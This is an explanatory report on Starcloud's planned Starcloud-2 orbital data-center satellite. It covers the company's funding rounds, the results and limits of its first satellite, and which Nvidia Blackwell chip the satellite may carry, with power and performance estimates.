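# Starcloud-2: the satellite planned to run an Nvidia Blackwell processor and an AWS server in orbit

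## What Starcloud-2 is and who is paying for it

Starcloud-2 is a satellite that Starcloud, a company in Redmond, Washington, plans to put into low Earth orbit to run computing work for paying customers. It would weigh about 450 kilograms, generate about 8 kilowatts of electricity, and carry AI chips from Nvidia and a server from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Starcloud had not announced a launch by early December 2026. Its latest known plan is to fly two satellites of this type in 2027 on rockets shared with other customers, according to The Next Web's August report *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book*. In March, the company was still aiming for October 2026.

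### Why put computers in orbit

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, and a data center is a building full of servers with the power and cooling to keep them running. AI servers rely on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images. GPUs suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. They handle both training, which sets a model's parameters from data, and inference, which uses the finished model to produce answers. Both take a lot of electricity. An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of them, whose main purpose is to do such computing for customers. Starcloud wants to put its satellites in low Earth orbit, which reaches up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground.

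The company's main argument is about power, as its chief executive, Philip Johnston, explained in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Greetings, Earthlings*. Johnston said a new 100-megawatt energy project can spend five to ten years on permits alone, particularly in North America. The large costs of a solar farm on the ground are permitted land, batteries and backup power for when the sun is down, and solar cells. A satellite needs no land, and in a suitable orbit it is in sunlight almost all the time, so it can do without most of the batteries. Johnston estimates that a square meter of panel yields eight times as much energy there as on Earth, while SiliconANGLE's *Space data center startup Starcloud raises $170M at $1.1B valuation* (2026) puts the gain at five times. These savings have to cover the cost of launch, and Johnston puts the break-even point at around $500 per kilogram, or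 closer to $1,000 if permitted land keeps getting more expensive.

That calculation is generous because it treats launch as the main extra cost of working in space, when cooling adds to the cost too. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. Starcloud at first counted this as an advantage and promised "low-cost passive radiative cooling" in its early pitch, *Data Centers in Space*. Johnston now estimates that the heat problem takes about 70 percent of the company's engineering time.

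The second argument for computing in orbit doesn't depend on cheap rockets. Satellites that photograph or scan the Earth already produce terabytes of raw data a day, and their operators have to send it to the ground before anyone can use it. A computer in orbit could analyze the data there and send down only the result, which is far smaller and arrives sooner. Johnston said in an interview for *Starcloud Raises $170M Series A at $1.1B Valuation*, in the space-industry publication Payload, that processing data from space can be profitable at the current launch cost of SpaceX's Falcon 9. Doing the work of data centers on the ground cannot be profitable at that cost, he said, "under any scenario". That work needs Starship, the much larger rocket SpaceX is developing, or something equally cheap. Starcloud-2 belongs to the Falcon 9 era, so it has to make its money mostly by processing data that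 is already in space.

### The company and its satellites

The company started in 2024 as Lumen Orbit (w.media, *Starcloud raises US$ 170 million for space-based data centers*, 2026). Johnston had worked on projects for national space agencies at the consultancy McKinsey, and traces the idea to a weekend trip to Starbase, the Texas site where SpaceX builds Starship. Johnston and Ezra Feilden, a friend from the same part of Britain, first looked at space-based solar power, an old proposal to collect sunlight in orbit and beam the energy down to Earth. Most of the energy is lost on the way. Because a large share of new power plants on Earth serve data centers anyway, the two asked whether data centers could be put in orbit instead, and published a white paper on the idea in 2024.

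Feilden, the chief technology officer, has a doctorate in materials engineering and spent a decade designing satellites. He specialized in solar arrays and other large structures that unfold in orbit, which is close to what Starcloud-2 requires. The third founder, chief engineer Adi Oltean, worked on the network software of SpaceX's Starlink satellites and before that ran language models on large groups of GPUs at Microsoft. The company went through Y Combinator, an accelerator that trains and backs startups. Johnston told GeekWire that the company was "fairly roundly pilloried" early on. It had 13 employees in March 2026, by Payload's count, and 25 in August.

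In its Y Combinator announcement, the company proposed training large AI models in space. Johnston now describes the planned satellites as machines for inference, and expects training to eventually make up less than one percent of all AI work. Training a leading model takes hundreds of megawatts in one place, which would require docking together a structure far larger than anything now in orbit. For inference, separate satellites can each answer queries on their own.

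Starcloud-1, the company's first satellite, weighed 60 kilograms and launched in November 2025 with an Nvidia H100, a type of GPU used in data centers on the ground. The company used it to train a small language model. According to SpaceNews' *Starcloud achieves unicorn status with $170 million raise for orbital data centers*, Starcloud-2 would weigh 450 kilograms and generate roughly 100 times as much power as Starcloud-1, while Starcloud-3 would weigh three tons and supply 200 kilowatts. Johnston expects one Starship to carry about 50 Starcloud-3 satellites. Starcloud-3 would have to produce about 67 watts per kilogram, nearly four times the roughly 18 watts per kilogram planned for Starcloud-2.

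Starcloud-2 is also meant to keep the company in business while it waits for the Starship rocket. "Until Starship is flying we can basically tread water", Johnston told SpaceNews, by launching Starcloud-2 on Falcon 9. Starcloud has asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 gigawatts of computing capacity. The two satellites booked for 2027 total 16 kilowatts, less than a millionth of that.

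In late November 2026 the US government cleared SpaceX to launch up to a million data-center satellites, according to *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026), an AFP story in Digital Journal. That makes SpaceX a competitor of Starcloud, which relies on its rockets. Starcloud has also added a side project, a computing payload due to travel to lunar orbit in 2028 on a Firefly Aerospace spacecraft, as Boyle (2026) reported at the end of September in *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*.

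### What the satellite is to carry

Starcloud has confirmed some of the equipment in its own words, while other items rest on press reports:

- GPUs and persistent storage (memory that keeps its contents without power). From the company: Starcloud described "a GPU cluster" on its web page for the satellite.
- A deployable radiator, a panel that unfolds in orbit to shed heat. From the company: Starcloud (2026), in its press release of March 30, called it the largest commercial one ever sent to space.
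- AWS Outposts hardware, meaning servers that AWS owns and manages but installs at a customer's site. From the company: CRN's *AWS Is Going To Space With Data Center Startup Starcloud* quotes Johnston's announcement.
- Hosted payloads, meaning equipment that other organizations pay to have carried. From the company: Johnston mentioned "a whole bunch" of them to SpaceNews, without naming the owners.
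- A GPU of the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's. From press reports: Payload included it, as did The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres*.
- A bitcoin-mining computer, built from chips that can do only that one job. From the same two press reports.

Although the Blackwell chip is the item most often associated with Starcloud-2, Starcloud's March release mentioned neither the chip nor an AWS server. It did list Nvidia, AWS and Google Cloud as partners on the mission. Nvidia wrote on its blog only that the startup "is looking to integrate" Blackwell on future launches. Two outlets reported the Blackwell plan in the week of a funding announcement, so they probably had it from the company, and there is no reason to doubt them. But a reported intention is weaker evidence of what will fly than a parts list, and the plan has changed since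 those reports in March 2026.

Starcloud now plans two satellites in 2027 instead of one in 2026. In its August funding announcement, it did not say how it would divide the equipment between them or whether the equipment list still applied. SiliconANGLE's *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (2026), published the same day, described the system less specifically, as AI chips, storage equipment and a data backup module.

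### The two funding rounds

Starcloud has raised about $450 million since 2024, nearly all of it in 2026. Before that, it had raised $34 million from investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, according to the Reuters story *Starcloud reaches $1.1 billion valuation as AI space race heats up* (Virginia Business, 2026).

On March 30, 2026, the company announced that it had raised $170 million at a $1.1 billion valuation in a Series A, the usual name for a startup's first large sale of shares to professional investors. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, led the first part of the investment with EQT Ventures taking part, and the two firms led the second part together. Some of the backers have experience in related businesses. EQT's parent group owns more than 70 data centers on the ground, and Monolith Power Systems, one of the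 smaller investors, makes chips that manage electrical power. Chetan Puttagunta, a partner at Benchmark, joined the board. Lists of the other investors differ slightly because Starcloud corrected its first press release. According to a note in Via Satellite's *Starcloud Raises $170M to Fund Orbital Data Center Plans*, the correction removed an investor, probably Macquarie Capital, which SpaceNews listed and the corrected release omits.

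Sources disagree about what this money was for. The Next Web listed Starcloud-2 first among its uses. Starcloud wrote in its release that the new capital would go toward designing and building Starcloud-3, as well as a factory, hiring and future launch contracts. It mentioned Starcloud-2 separately, as something it would launch later that year. Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Starcloud on the deal, wrote of "next-generation satellites", which could mean either. The company's own wording deserves more weight, and it suggests that the money was meant for Starcloud-3 rather than Starcloud-2.

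Starcloud raised the second round on August 21, extending the Series A by $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion, more than double the March figure (Jayaprakash, *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at US$2.3 billion in latest funding*, Reuters). The valuation is "post-money", meaning that it includes the new cash, so the August investors bought about 11 percent of the company. Manhattan West, an investment firm that had also joined the March round, led this one. Benchmark and EQT invested again, and new investors included Nvidia and Cisco Investments, the network equipment maker's investment arm.

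Nvidia now owns part of Starcloud, which flies its chips, and is working with the company on a later module built for space. The investment shows that Nvidia takes Starcloud seriously. Johnston told the news site TechCrunch that Nvidia had examined the technology more closely than any venture capital firm did, and that flight data from Starcloud-1 persuaded it. The investment is weaker evidence that orbital computing makes business sense, because Nvidia gains from any new place to put GPUs and the sum seems to have been modest. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reported it as $25 million, a tenth of the round, based on one unnamed source. Neither company has confirmed the figure. In June, Masayoshi Son, another rich backer of AI and the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, dismissed data centers in space as a bet on the AI race rather than a business.

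The August money is again intended for purposes beyond Starcloud-2. According to the announcement, published in StorageNewsletter's *Starcloud Raises $250 Million at $2.3 Billion Valuation to Scale AI* (2026), it will pay for manufacturing capacity, engineering work with Nvidia and future launches. Buying launches has become urgent. Payload's *Starcloud Announces $250M Series A Extension* described the round as partly a response to a looming shortage of rockets, with SpaceX preparing to retire Falcon 9 and pausing new bookings for shared launches.

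### What Starcloud-2 costs

Neither of Starcloud's funding announcements gives a cost for Starcloud-2, nor does the press coverage of them. Johnston told SpaceNews that the hosted payloads "actually cover the whole cost of the development" and that the satellite will be the company's first to bring in more revenue than it costs to design, build and launch. If so, customers are paying for Starcloud-2, and the $420 million that investors put up in 2026 is mostly for what comes after it.

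This may well be true. Satellite operators sell space aboard to others, and Johnston told Reuters that the company had committed contracts, mainly to serve Earth-observation and US military satellites. But nobody outside the company can check it without knowing at least the cost of the satellite and the value of the contracts, and Starcloud has given neither. The closest comparison is Starcloud-1, which the company says it designed, built and launched with $3 million of early funding. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of Starcloud-2, a satellite seven and a half times as heavy, with a hundred times the power and a large radiator that has to unfold in orbit.

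The change of plan makes the claim even harder to judge. Johnston made it in March, about one satellite due to launch that year. Two satellites need two sets of chips and two places on a rocket, and each month of delay adds salaries before the satellites can start work. Customers may have paid enough in advance to cover these extra costs too, but if they have not, investors are paying for part of Starcloud-2.

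## What the first satellite showed and left open

Most of what Starcloud knows about running data-center chips in space comes from Starcloud-1, which has been in orbit for 13 months. According to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*, the main goal was to test whether a high-power GPU could work reliably in a vacuum, under radiation and through repeated heating and cooling. Starcloud also wanted to show that it could keep such a chip powered and cooled for the life of the satellite. The evidence about the chip is encouraging so far, but there is much less evidence about power and cooling because the satellite is too small to run its main GPU at full load for more than a fraction of the day.

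### A year in orbit

SpaceX launched Starcloud-1 from Cape Canaveral on November 2, 2025, on a shared Falcon 9 launch. A year later, the satellite was circling the Earth every 95 minutes at a height of about 500 kilometers, according to Sonik's *STARCLOUD-1*, a page of tracking data and ground station reports. By then it had completed about 5,600 orbits.

Starcloud's business plan depends on a different kind of orbit from Starcloud-1's. The plan calls for a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, which passes near the poles and follows the line between day and night, so that the satellite is almost always in sunlight. Starcloud-1 stays within about 45 degrees of the equator, and a satellite at its altitude can spend up to 36 minutes of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. It therefore runs on batteries "a lot of the time", as Johnston said in MCJ's *AI Hits a Power Wall. Starcloud Launches Data Centers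 Into Orbit* (2026).

The satellite was still in orbit in early November 2026. Ground stations received its radio signals as late as November 7, and Sonik rated 64 percent of the 74 attempts to listen over the previous month as successful. The signals show that the radio and its power supply work, but not whether the GPUs are still running. SatNOGS, a volunteer network of ground stations, listed no decoder for the satellite's data in its *STARCLOUD-1* record in May.

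Even at 500 kilometers, air slows a satellite down. Starcloud-1's orbital period in late February, according to *Spacecraft information*, differed slightly from its period in November, which means that it sank about 8 kilometers in between. Orbital Radar's *STARCLOUD-1* estimates that it has one to three years left. Johnston said in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* that the company's early satellites have to work without repairs for their whole lives, typically around five years, but Starcloud-1 will probably burn up before it is that old.

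### An H100 packed in wax

Starcloud modified the H100 before flying it. Johnston told MCJ that the engineers "completely ripped apart" the unit and removed 80 percent of its mass, including the heat sinks, the casing and the AC-to-DC converter. They then submerged the entire motherboard and its power systems in a phase-change material, which AI Outcomes' *Ep36 First GPU trains & inferences in space!* (2025) identifies as a wax.

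Wax stays at almost the same temperature while it melts, even though it absorbs a lot of heat, so it can absorb a burst of heat from the chip. Afterwards the satellite slowly radiates the heat away and the wax hardens again. If the chip keeps working after all the wax has melted, it heats up and has to slow down or stop. Paraffin, a common wax for this purpose, absorbs roughly 200 kilojoules per kilogram as it melts. A GPU that gives off 700 watts would melt a kilogram in about five minutes and 10 kilograms, a sixth of the satellite's mass, in less than an hour. "We can't run that continuously", Johnston told Sequoia Capital. Starcloud-2 will instead pump liquid past the chips and out to a radiator.

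The satellite carries other GPUs besides the H100. Johnston told Sequoia Capital, McKinsey and Bloomberg that it has five in total, so that number is probably right. The makers are less certain. He told Sequoia that all five came from Nvidia, but told Bloomberg that three came from Nvidia and three from Arm, which adds up to six.

### What the satellite ran

Starcloud announced its first results in December 2025, less than six weeks after the launch. For one of them, it trained a language model on the H100 using the complete works of Shakespeare, which come to less than a million words, while leading models train on trillions. It used NanoGPT, a compact program that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote for training small models. GeekWire quoted the line "They can it like you from me speak" as an example of the finished model's broken Shakespearean English.

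Neither GeekWire's report nor Starcloud's web page on the satellite gives the model's number of parameters or the length of the training run. The model was probably small and the run short. Karpathy's instructions for NanoGPT include an exercise that trains a model on a shorter sample of Shakespeare in about three minutes on a single A100, the data-center GPU that came before the H100. If Starcloud did something similar, the run proved that an H100 can do its normal work in orbit but was a weak test of endurance.

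Starcloud also ran a model from Gemma, a family that Google lets anyone download. Asked for a witty first statement, the model produced "Greetings, Earthlings!" and some remarks about a blue and green planet. Starcloud describes its December achievement as running "a version of Gemini", Google's main commercial model, and Johnston uses the same phrase in interviews. This is almost certainly the same demonstration. Google built Gemma with the technology behind Gemini, the reply from orbit included the words "I'm Gemma", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, credited Gemma in his congratulations. Google's Gemma models at the time ranged from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and any of them would fit in the memory of one H100, so the name alone leaves the model's size uncertain by a factor of 100.

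Starcloud cites public congratulations from Hassabis, Karpathy and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as outside confirmation. Hassabis and Karpathy know the software better than almost anyone, but none of the three mentioned having checked any data. Nvidia's investment is better evidence, because if the flight data helped persuade the company, people who know the chip well have seen how it behaved and liked the result. There is little reason to doubt that the demonstrations happened, but it is much harder to judge from outside how heavily they loaded the hardware.

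The demonstration closest to what Starcloud wants to sell used data from Capella Space, whose satellites make images with synthetic-aperture radar (SAR). SAR works at night and through cloud, and builds its images from large volumes of raw echoes. In December 2025 the radar work was still planned for the following year. By March 2026, according to The Next Web, Starcloud was processing Capella's data in orbit, and in SpaceNews' *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites* Johnston called Starcloud the first company to do "high-powered inference on SAR data". Neither article quotes Capella or gives the amount of data, the processing time or any results of the analysis.

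It is also unclear how the data reached Starcloud-1. Starcloud's sales pitch depends on customers' satellites sending it their raw data by laser. Johnston told MCJ that Starcloud-2 will carry three optical terminals for these laser links, and he told Sequoia Capital that such deliveries were something for the future. Starcloud may have sent Capella's data up from the ground. In that case the demonstration tested the analysis but not the time saving, because the data had already gone through the slow transmission to the ground that customers would pay to avoid.

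### The GPU that failed

The H100 seems to have held up well. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that no fault in the chip itself had yet forced a restart. He said the power delivery and solid-state drives might need more attention, but didn't say whether either had failed.

Another Nvidia GPU on board, an A6000 made for desktop workstations, did fail. The Next Web reported that it was lost during the launch but gave no cause. The timing suggests vibration or shock, because a rocket shakes its cargo hard for several minutes, while radiation has hardly any time to do damage. But satellites on shared rockets usually launch switched off, so Starcloud may have discovered the failure only when it first turned the card on in orbit. From the ground, a cracked joint, a loose connector and a bad power supply can be indistinguishable.

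If vibration broke the card, sturdier mounting and a harder shake test before launch should prevent a repeat on Starcloud-2. A power supply fault would be more worrying, because the new satellite has to handle far more power and Johnston has already named power delivery as a weak spot. One loss among five GPUs is too small a sample to give a failure rate. But nobody will be able to replace a card on Starcloud-2 either, so the company needs enough spare capacity to keep its promises to customers after losing one.

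The H100's good record comes from part-time use, because Starcloud-1 has too little power to run the chip all the time. A chip is most vulnerable to stray particles while it is running.

### How long the H100 can run

Johnston has made two statements about the increase in power from Starcloud-1 to Starcloud-2 that seem to conflict. He told McKinsey that Starcloud-1 is "roughly" a one-kilowatt satellite and that its successor is a ten-kilowatt system, a tenfold increase. More recent descriptions of Starcloud-2 give 8 kilowatts. But in December 2025 he told MCJ that the increase would be a hundredfold.

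Both statements can be true. In the MCJ interview, Johnston explained that one kilowatt is the first satellite's peak draw, the most it uses at any moment. Batteries can supply that much for a while even if the solar panels produce far less. A hundredth of Starcloud-2's 8 to 10 kilowatts is 80 to 100 watts, about as much as an incandescent light bulb uses.

This makes it possible to estimate how long the H100 can run, though the estimate rests on a round number from interviews rather than on measurements. An H100 plug-in card draws about 350 watts at full load, and the most powerful version draws 700 watts. Introl's *Orbital Data Centers* also gives 700 watts for the chip on Starcloud-1, but Introl is a vendor and wrongly places the satellite in an orbit along the line between day and night, so its account needs some caution. The table shows what share of the time each load could run if it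 received all the power the satellite generates.

| Power used while running | Supply of 80 watts | Supply of 100 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 350 watts (H100 as a plug-in card) | 23% of the time, or 5.5 hours a day | 29%, or 6.9 hours a day |
| 700 watts (most powerful H100) | 11%, or 2.7 hours a day | 14%, or 3.4 hours a day |
| 1,000 watts (peak draw of the whole satellite) | 8%, or 1.9 hours a day | 10%, or 2.4 hours a day |

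The bottom row is probably the most realistic, because a GPU needs a host processor and memory, and the satellite's radio and steering systems need power around the clock. About two hours a day at full load is therefore a reasonable guess. The true figure could be lower, because 80 to 100 watts may be what the panels produce in full sunlight, not their average over an orbit partly in shadow. The chip could also run for longer each day if Starcloud ran it below full load. Even in the table's most generous entry, the H100 can run at full load less than a third of the time.

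### Left for Starcloud-2

At two hours a day, the H100 on Starcloud-1 would have run for about 800 hours since launch. A busy GPU in a data center on the ground, which runs almost all day, every day, does that in five weeks. The most generous estimate for the H100 is equivalent to just under four months of such use. The schedule in orbit is harsher in one respect, because repeated starts and stops heat and cool the chip, which strains its solder joints. But it doesn't test how a chip holds up after a year or more of continuous work at full power, which is the kind of use Starcloud wants to sell.

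The limited power also made cooling easy. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a satellite that generates 80 to 100 watts has to shed only about that much heat on average, plus what it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. The wax spread out the bursts of heat. Starcloud-2 would have to shed about 100 times as much heat from its equipment, continuously, through a radiator that Starcloud has tested only on the ground.

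The mission also did not show that several large GPUs can work together in orbit. Starcloud-1 has five GPUs, but the company credits its demonstrations to the H100, and at least one of the others no longer works. The chips in a cluster share power, cooling and data systems, and a fault in any of these can stop every chip at once. Johnston told McKinsey that calling Starcloud-1 a data center "is a stretch" and that Starcloud-2 would be the first satellite the company could plausibly call one.

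It is less clear whether Starcloud-1 has had paying users. In December 2025 Johnston told MCJ that "actual paid workloads from government customers" were coming up. He later told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud was already running work for military customers on the satellite, and The Next Web described the Capella project as its first commercial use. Starcloud may well have been paid for some of this work, although Johnston named no military customer and no price. Running a few jobs scheduled around the satellite's batteries is much easier than running a cloud service, where customers expect a computer to be available whenever they need it. Starcloud-1 could not have offered such a service because it could compute for only two hours a day.

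## The Blackwell processor and Nvidia's part in the mission

Starcloud-2 would have enough power to run a stronger chip than the H100 around the clock. If the press reports of March 2026 still hold, that chip will be a Blackwell. Starcloud has not said which Blackwell GPU it plans to fly, and Nvidia sells them in versions ranging from modules that draw about 100 watts to data-center processors that draw up to 1,400.

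### Which Blackwell chip

The two most likely candidates for the processor are the B200, Nvidia's standard Blackwell GPU for data centers, and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a smaller plug-in card. YesPress' company profile *The data center is leaving the planet* names the B200 but is a weak source. The better-informed reports are less specific. Payload mentioned "a Blackwell chip", and The Next Web described several GPUs, including one Blackwell.

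The chip may not be a B200, because both March reports mention a single Blackwell chip, and Nvidia (2025), in its Blackwell data sheet, offers the B200 only in servers with eight GPUs. To fly just one, Starcloud would have to build its own circuit board for it, probably with Nvidia's help. The RTX PRO 6000 comes on its own card, and Starcloud has already flown an older card from the same line, the A6000 that failed on Starcloud-1. However, when Nvidia (2026) announced its space products in March, it recommended the RTX PRO 6000 for processing satellite data on the ground, not in orbit. Starcloud also has an obvious reason to want the flagship B200, since it made its name with the first H100 in space. The B200 is therefore a reasonable guess, but the evidence doesn't confirm it.

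Starcloud's phrase "a GPU cluster" implies more than one GPU, but no source gives the total or identifies any GPU other than the Blackwell.

By August, Starcloud had stopped mentioning the Blackwell chip in its announcements. Its press release, as StorageNewsletter published it, mentions the H100 and a future Nvidia module for space but neither Blackwell nor Starcloud-2. The simplest explanation is that Starcloud was announcing Nvidia's investment and wanted to talk about Nvidia's newest product. But the plan may also have changed. According to The Next Web, Nvidia said in July that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, was in full production for customers on the ground. A Blackwell chip launched in 2027 would therefore be a generation old. But replacing it would mean designing new heat sinks and repeating the radiation tests, a good reason for a company with 25 employees to keep Blackwell.

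### The H100 and the B200 compared

The B200 is the more demanding of the two candidates and the only model named in any report. The table compares it with the most powerful version of the H100, using the data sheets for both chips. AI chips get much of their speed from low-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in 16, 8 or even 4 bits instead of the usual 32. A petaFLOPS is a million billion calculations per second. Nvidia's headline figures for low precision apply only when half the numbers in a model are zeros in a regular pattern, which the chip can skip. Few models meet that condition, so the table uses the ordinary figures, which are half as high. Lenovo Press, the server maker's documentation site, lists both sets of figures for the B200.

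| | H100 | B200 | B200 gain | Gain per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 180 GB | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Memory speed | 3.35 TB per second | 7.7 TB per second | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2 petaFLOPS | 4.5 petaFLOPS | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 4-bit arithmetic | none | 9 petaFLOPS | 4.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed | 3.2 times |
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 0.067 petaFLOPS | 0.075 petaFLOPS | 1.1 times | 0.8 times |
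| Maximum power | 700 W | 1,000 W | | |

The last column, performance per watt, matters most on a satellite because Starcloud-2 can never have more than its 8 kilowatts, while a data center on the ground can buy more electricity. For most AI work, the B200 does about 60 percent more computing per watt than the H100, and about three times as much if the customer's model still works well at 4-bit precision.

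The B200 offers less of an advantage for radar data. Programs that turn raw radar echoes into an image usually use 32-bit numbers. The B200 is barely faster than the H100 at 32-bit calculations and draws 43 percent more power. Its faster memory should make up for some of this, because these programs spend much of their time moving data. Its larger memory also helps. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that a radar satellite may collect five gigabytes a second. At that rate, a B200 could hold 36 seconds of raw data at once, compared with 16 seconds for an H100.

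Johnston expects more from Blackwell than the table suggests. In Nvidia's *How Starcloud Is Bringing Data Centers to Outer Space*, he predicted improvements of up to ten times over Hopper, the H100's generation. Nvidia projects a 15-fold gain per GPU for answering queries, but that figure compares one server of eight B200s with eight servers of eight H100s each, all running a model of 1.8 trillion parameters. A model that large has to be spread over several H100 servers, which then lose time exchanging data. Starcloud-2 could not run it on either chip. A more realistic expectation is two to five times the H100's speed.

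### A model that fits on one chip

A GPU works fastest when the whole model is in its own memory. Take a language model with 70 billion parameters, a common size for a capable open model. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, its weights take up

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB.

That is too much for one H100 but fits on one B200 and leaves 40 GB free. The chip uses some of that space for the text it is processing. In Llama 3 70B, Meta's open model of this size, each token (a word or piece of a word) takes about a third of a megabyte, so 40 GB holds roughly 120,000 tokens.

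To write one token for a single user, the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory once. A B200 can read the 140 GB of weights in 18 milliseconds, which limits it to about 55 tokens per second. Two H100s sharing the model could write at most 48 tokens per second while drawing 1,400 watts instead of 1,000, and the model would stop working if either chip failed. If Starcloud-2 carries a B200, running such a model at close to 55 tokens per second after a year in orbit would show that the chip's memory and cooling still work as they should.

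The advantage shrinks if the customer accepts lower precision. At 8 bits, the weights take up 70 GB and just fit on an H100, with room for about 30,000 tokens. They would also fit on an RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 GB. A model that looks for ships in radar images is usually far smaller. A B200 is therefore most useful to customers who want to run large general-purpose models in orbit, and Starcloud has yet to show that it has many such customers.

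### How many would run on 8 kilowatts

Eight B200s at full power would use the satellite's entire supply. They also need ordinary processors, memory, storage and network chips, which draw power too, and some power is lost in converting the voltage. Nvidia gives a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts for a complete server with eight B200s, or 1.8 kilowatts per GPU. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, a profile by a chip research firm, puts the figure per GPU at roughly 1.7 kilowatts. Weight is less of a problem, because Nvidia lists the board that holds all eight GPUs at 32 kilograms, about 7 percent of Starcloud-2's planned mass.

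Starcloud could use less power than that, perhaps 1.25 kilowatts per GPU, because its satellite needs no fans and its engineers have already removed most of the mass from an H100 unit. The satellite also has to power its coolant pumps, radio, lasers and steering, the AWS server, the bitcoin miner and other customers' equipment. Starcloud has not published a power budget, so the table uses three guesses for these other loads.

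| Other loads | Left for GPUs | B200s at 1.8 kW each | B200s at 1.25 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 7 kW | 3 | 5 |
| 2 kW | 6 kW | 3 | 4 |
| 4 kW | 4 kW | 2 | 3 |

Three chips is a sensible central estimate. Starcloud could fit one or two more by capping each chip's power below 1,000 watts, since a GPU's speed usually falls proportionally less than its power use.

A power shortage therefore doesn't explain the March reports of a single Blackwell chip, since one B200 with its supporting electronics would use less than a quarter of the supply. Starcloud may need the rest for the other GPUs and the customers' equipment, or it may want to try one new chip before relying on several. Starcloud-1 lost one of its five GPUs, and if Starcloud-2 carries only one Blackwell chip, a single bad connection would end that part of its mission.

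### Why a data-center chip

Satellites already carry AI computers that are much easier to power and cool. Nvidia's version is Jetson Orin, a family of small modules for processing camera, navigation and sensor data on board. Kepler Communications, which is building a data network in orbit, uses Jetson Orin to route traffic between its satellites. EDGX, a maker of satellite computers, puts it in a unit that has already flown and that the company offers for five-year missions, according to Nvidia's list of partners.

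The largest Orin module draws up to 60 watts and is not clearly more efficient than a B200. By Nvidia's headline figures, the module does about 4.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for a B200, or 5 trillion if the power used by the B200's share of the server is included. The module is limited by its memory, which holds at most 64 GB and is nearly 40 times slower than a B200's. The 70-billion-parameter model would fit only at 4 bits, and would then produce about 6 tokens per second, compared with a limit of about 220 on a B200.

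Starcloud also has a commercial reason to avoid the small modules. An operator that wants to find ships in its images can put a Jetson on its own satellite and never send the raw data to anyone, so Starcloud has something to sell only if it can do work too heavy for a Jetson. Johnston said in Nvidia's post that Starcloud has to compete with the kind of work a data center on Earth can run. Customers can also run the same software on a B200 in orbit as on one on Earth, without rewriting it.

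Radiation-hardened processors, built to survive years in space, are even further from what Starcloud needs. The RAD750, which controls NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, runs at no more than 200 megahertz and has about 10 million transistors, compared with 208 billion in a B200. The RAD750 is an excellent choice for a rover, which needs reliable control, but it could not run a modern language model at a useful speed.

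Starcloud gives up most of its margin for error in exchange for speed. Nvidia did not design the B200 to withstand radiation. Its standard server works in a room at 10 to 35 degrees Celsius, where a technician can replace a part within hours, and SemiAnalysis counts faults that need human intervention among the unsolved problems of computing in orbit. Blackwell chips have a dedicated engine that detects early signs of failure. An operator on the ground can use its warnings to schedule a repair, but in orbit Starcloud could only move the work to another chip, if it has one to spare.

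### From startup support to a chip for orbit

Nvidia's help began with Inception, its free program for startups. In Nvidia's post, Johnston called the program "critical" because it gave Starcloud GPUs, technical support and contact with Nvidia's experts. Inception has many thousands of members, so membership alone is weak evidence of how seriously Nvidia took the idea.

Starcloud and Nvidia have worked more closely since Starcloud-1 flew. Nvidia now uses the satellite's H100 data in its design work, according to Payload, and Johnston told SpaceNews that Starcloud works with the Nvidia team that makes hardware rugged. Nvidia also invested in Starcloud in August. The exchange makes sense for both companies, since Nvidia can test a chip in a particle beam for a day but had no H100 of its own in orbit to observe for a year.

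The main joint project is the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module. Mobility Engineering's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* (2026) describes it as the space-qualified version of Nvidia's Rubin platform, which combines a GPU and a general-purpose processor with networking and storage chips. Nvidia announced the module in March 2026 and promised up to 25 times the inference computing of an H100. That figure probably compares the Rubin GPU's 50 petaFLOPS at 4 bits with the H100's 2 petaFLOPS at 8 bits. Measured the same way, a B200 is 4.5 times as fast as an H100, so the module would be five or six times as fast as a B200.

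In August the module did not exist yet. Starcloud hoped to fly it in late 2028, and The Next Web reported that its engineers were still working out how hot the chip should run, where to put the shielding and how to get the hardware through a launch. A hotter chip needs a smaller radiator but wears out sooner, and shielding adds mass that has to survive the vibration of launch.

Nvidia had more than one partner for the module from the start. In the March announcement, Baiju Bhatt of Aetherflux, which also wants to run AI in orbit, said his company would use it too. Starcloud expected its satellites to serve as an early flight platform for the new hardware, which would give it a head start.

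### Kyber Galaxy

That advantage looked much weaker after December 1, 2026, when Nvidia presented Kyber Galaxy, a computer for orbital data centers that it had designed with SpaceX. *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026) describes a system of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 processors with no internal cables. It tolerates radiation, recovers from errors caused by stray particles, and avoids materials that give off gas in a vacuum. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that it is one-third the size and weight of the rack Nvidia sells for use on the ground.

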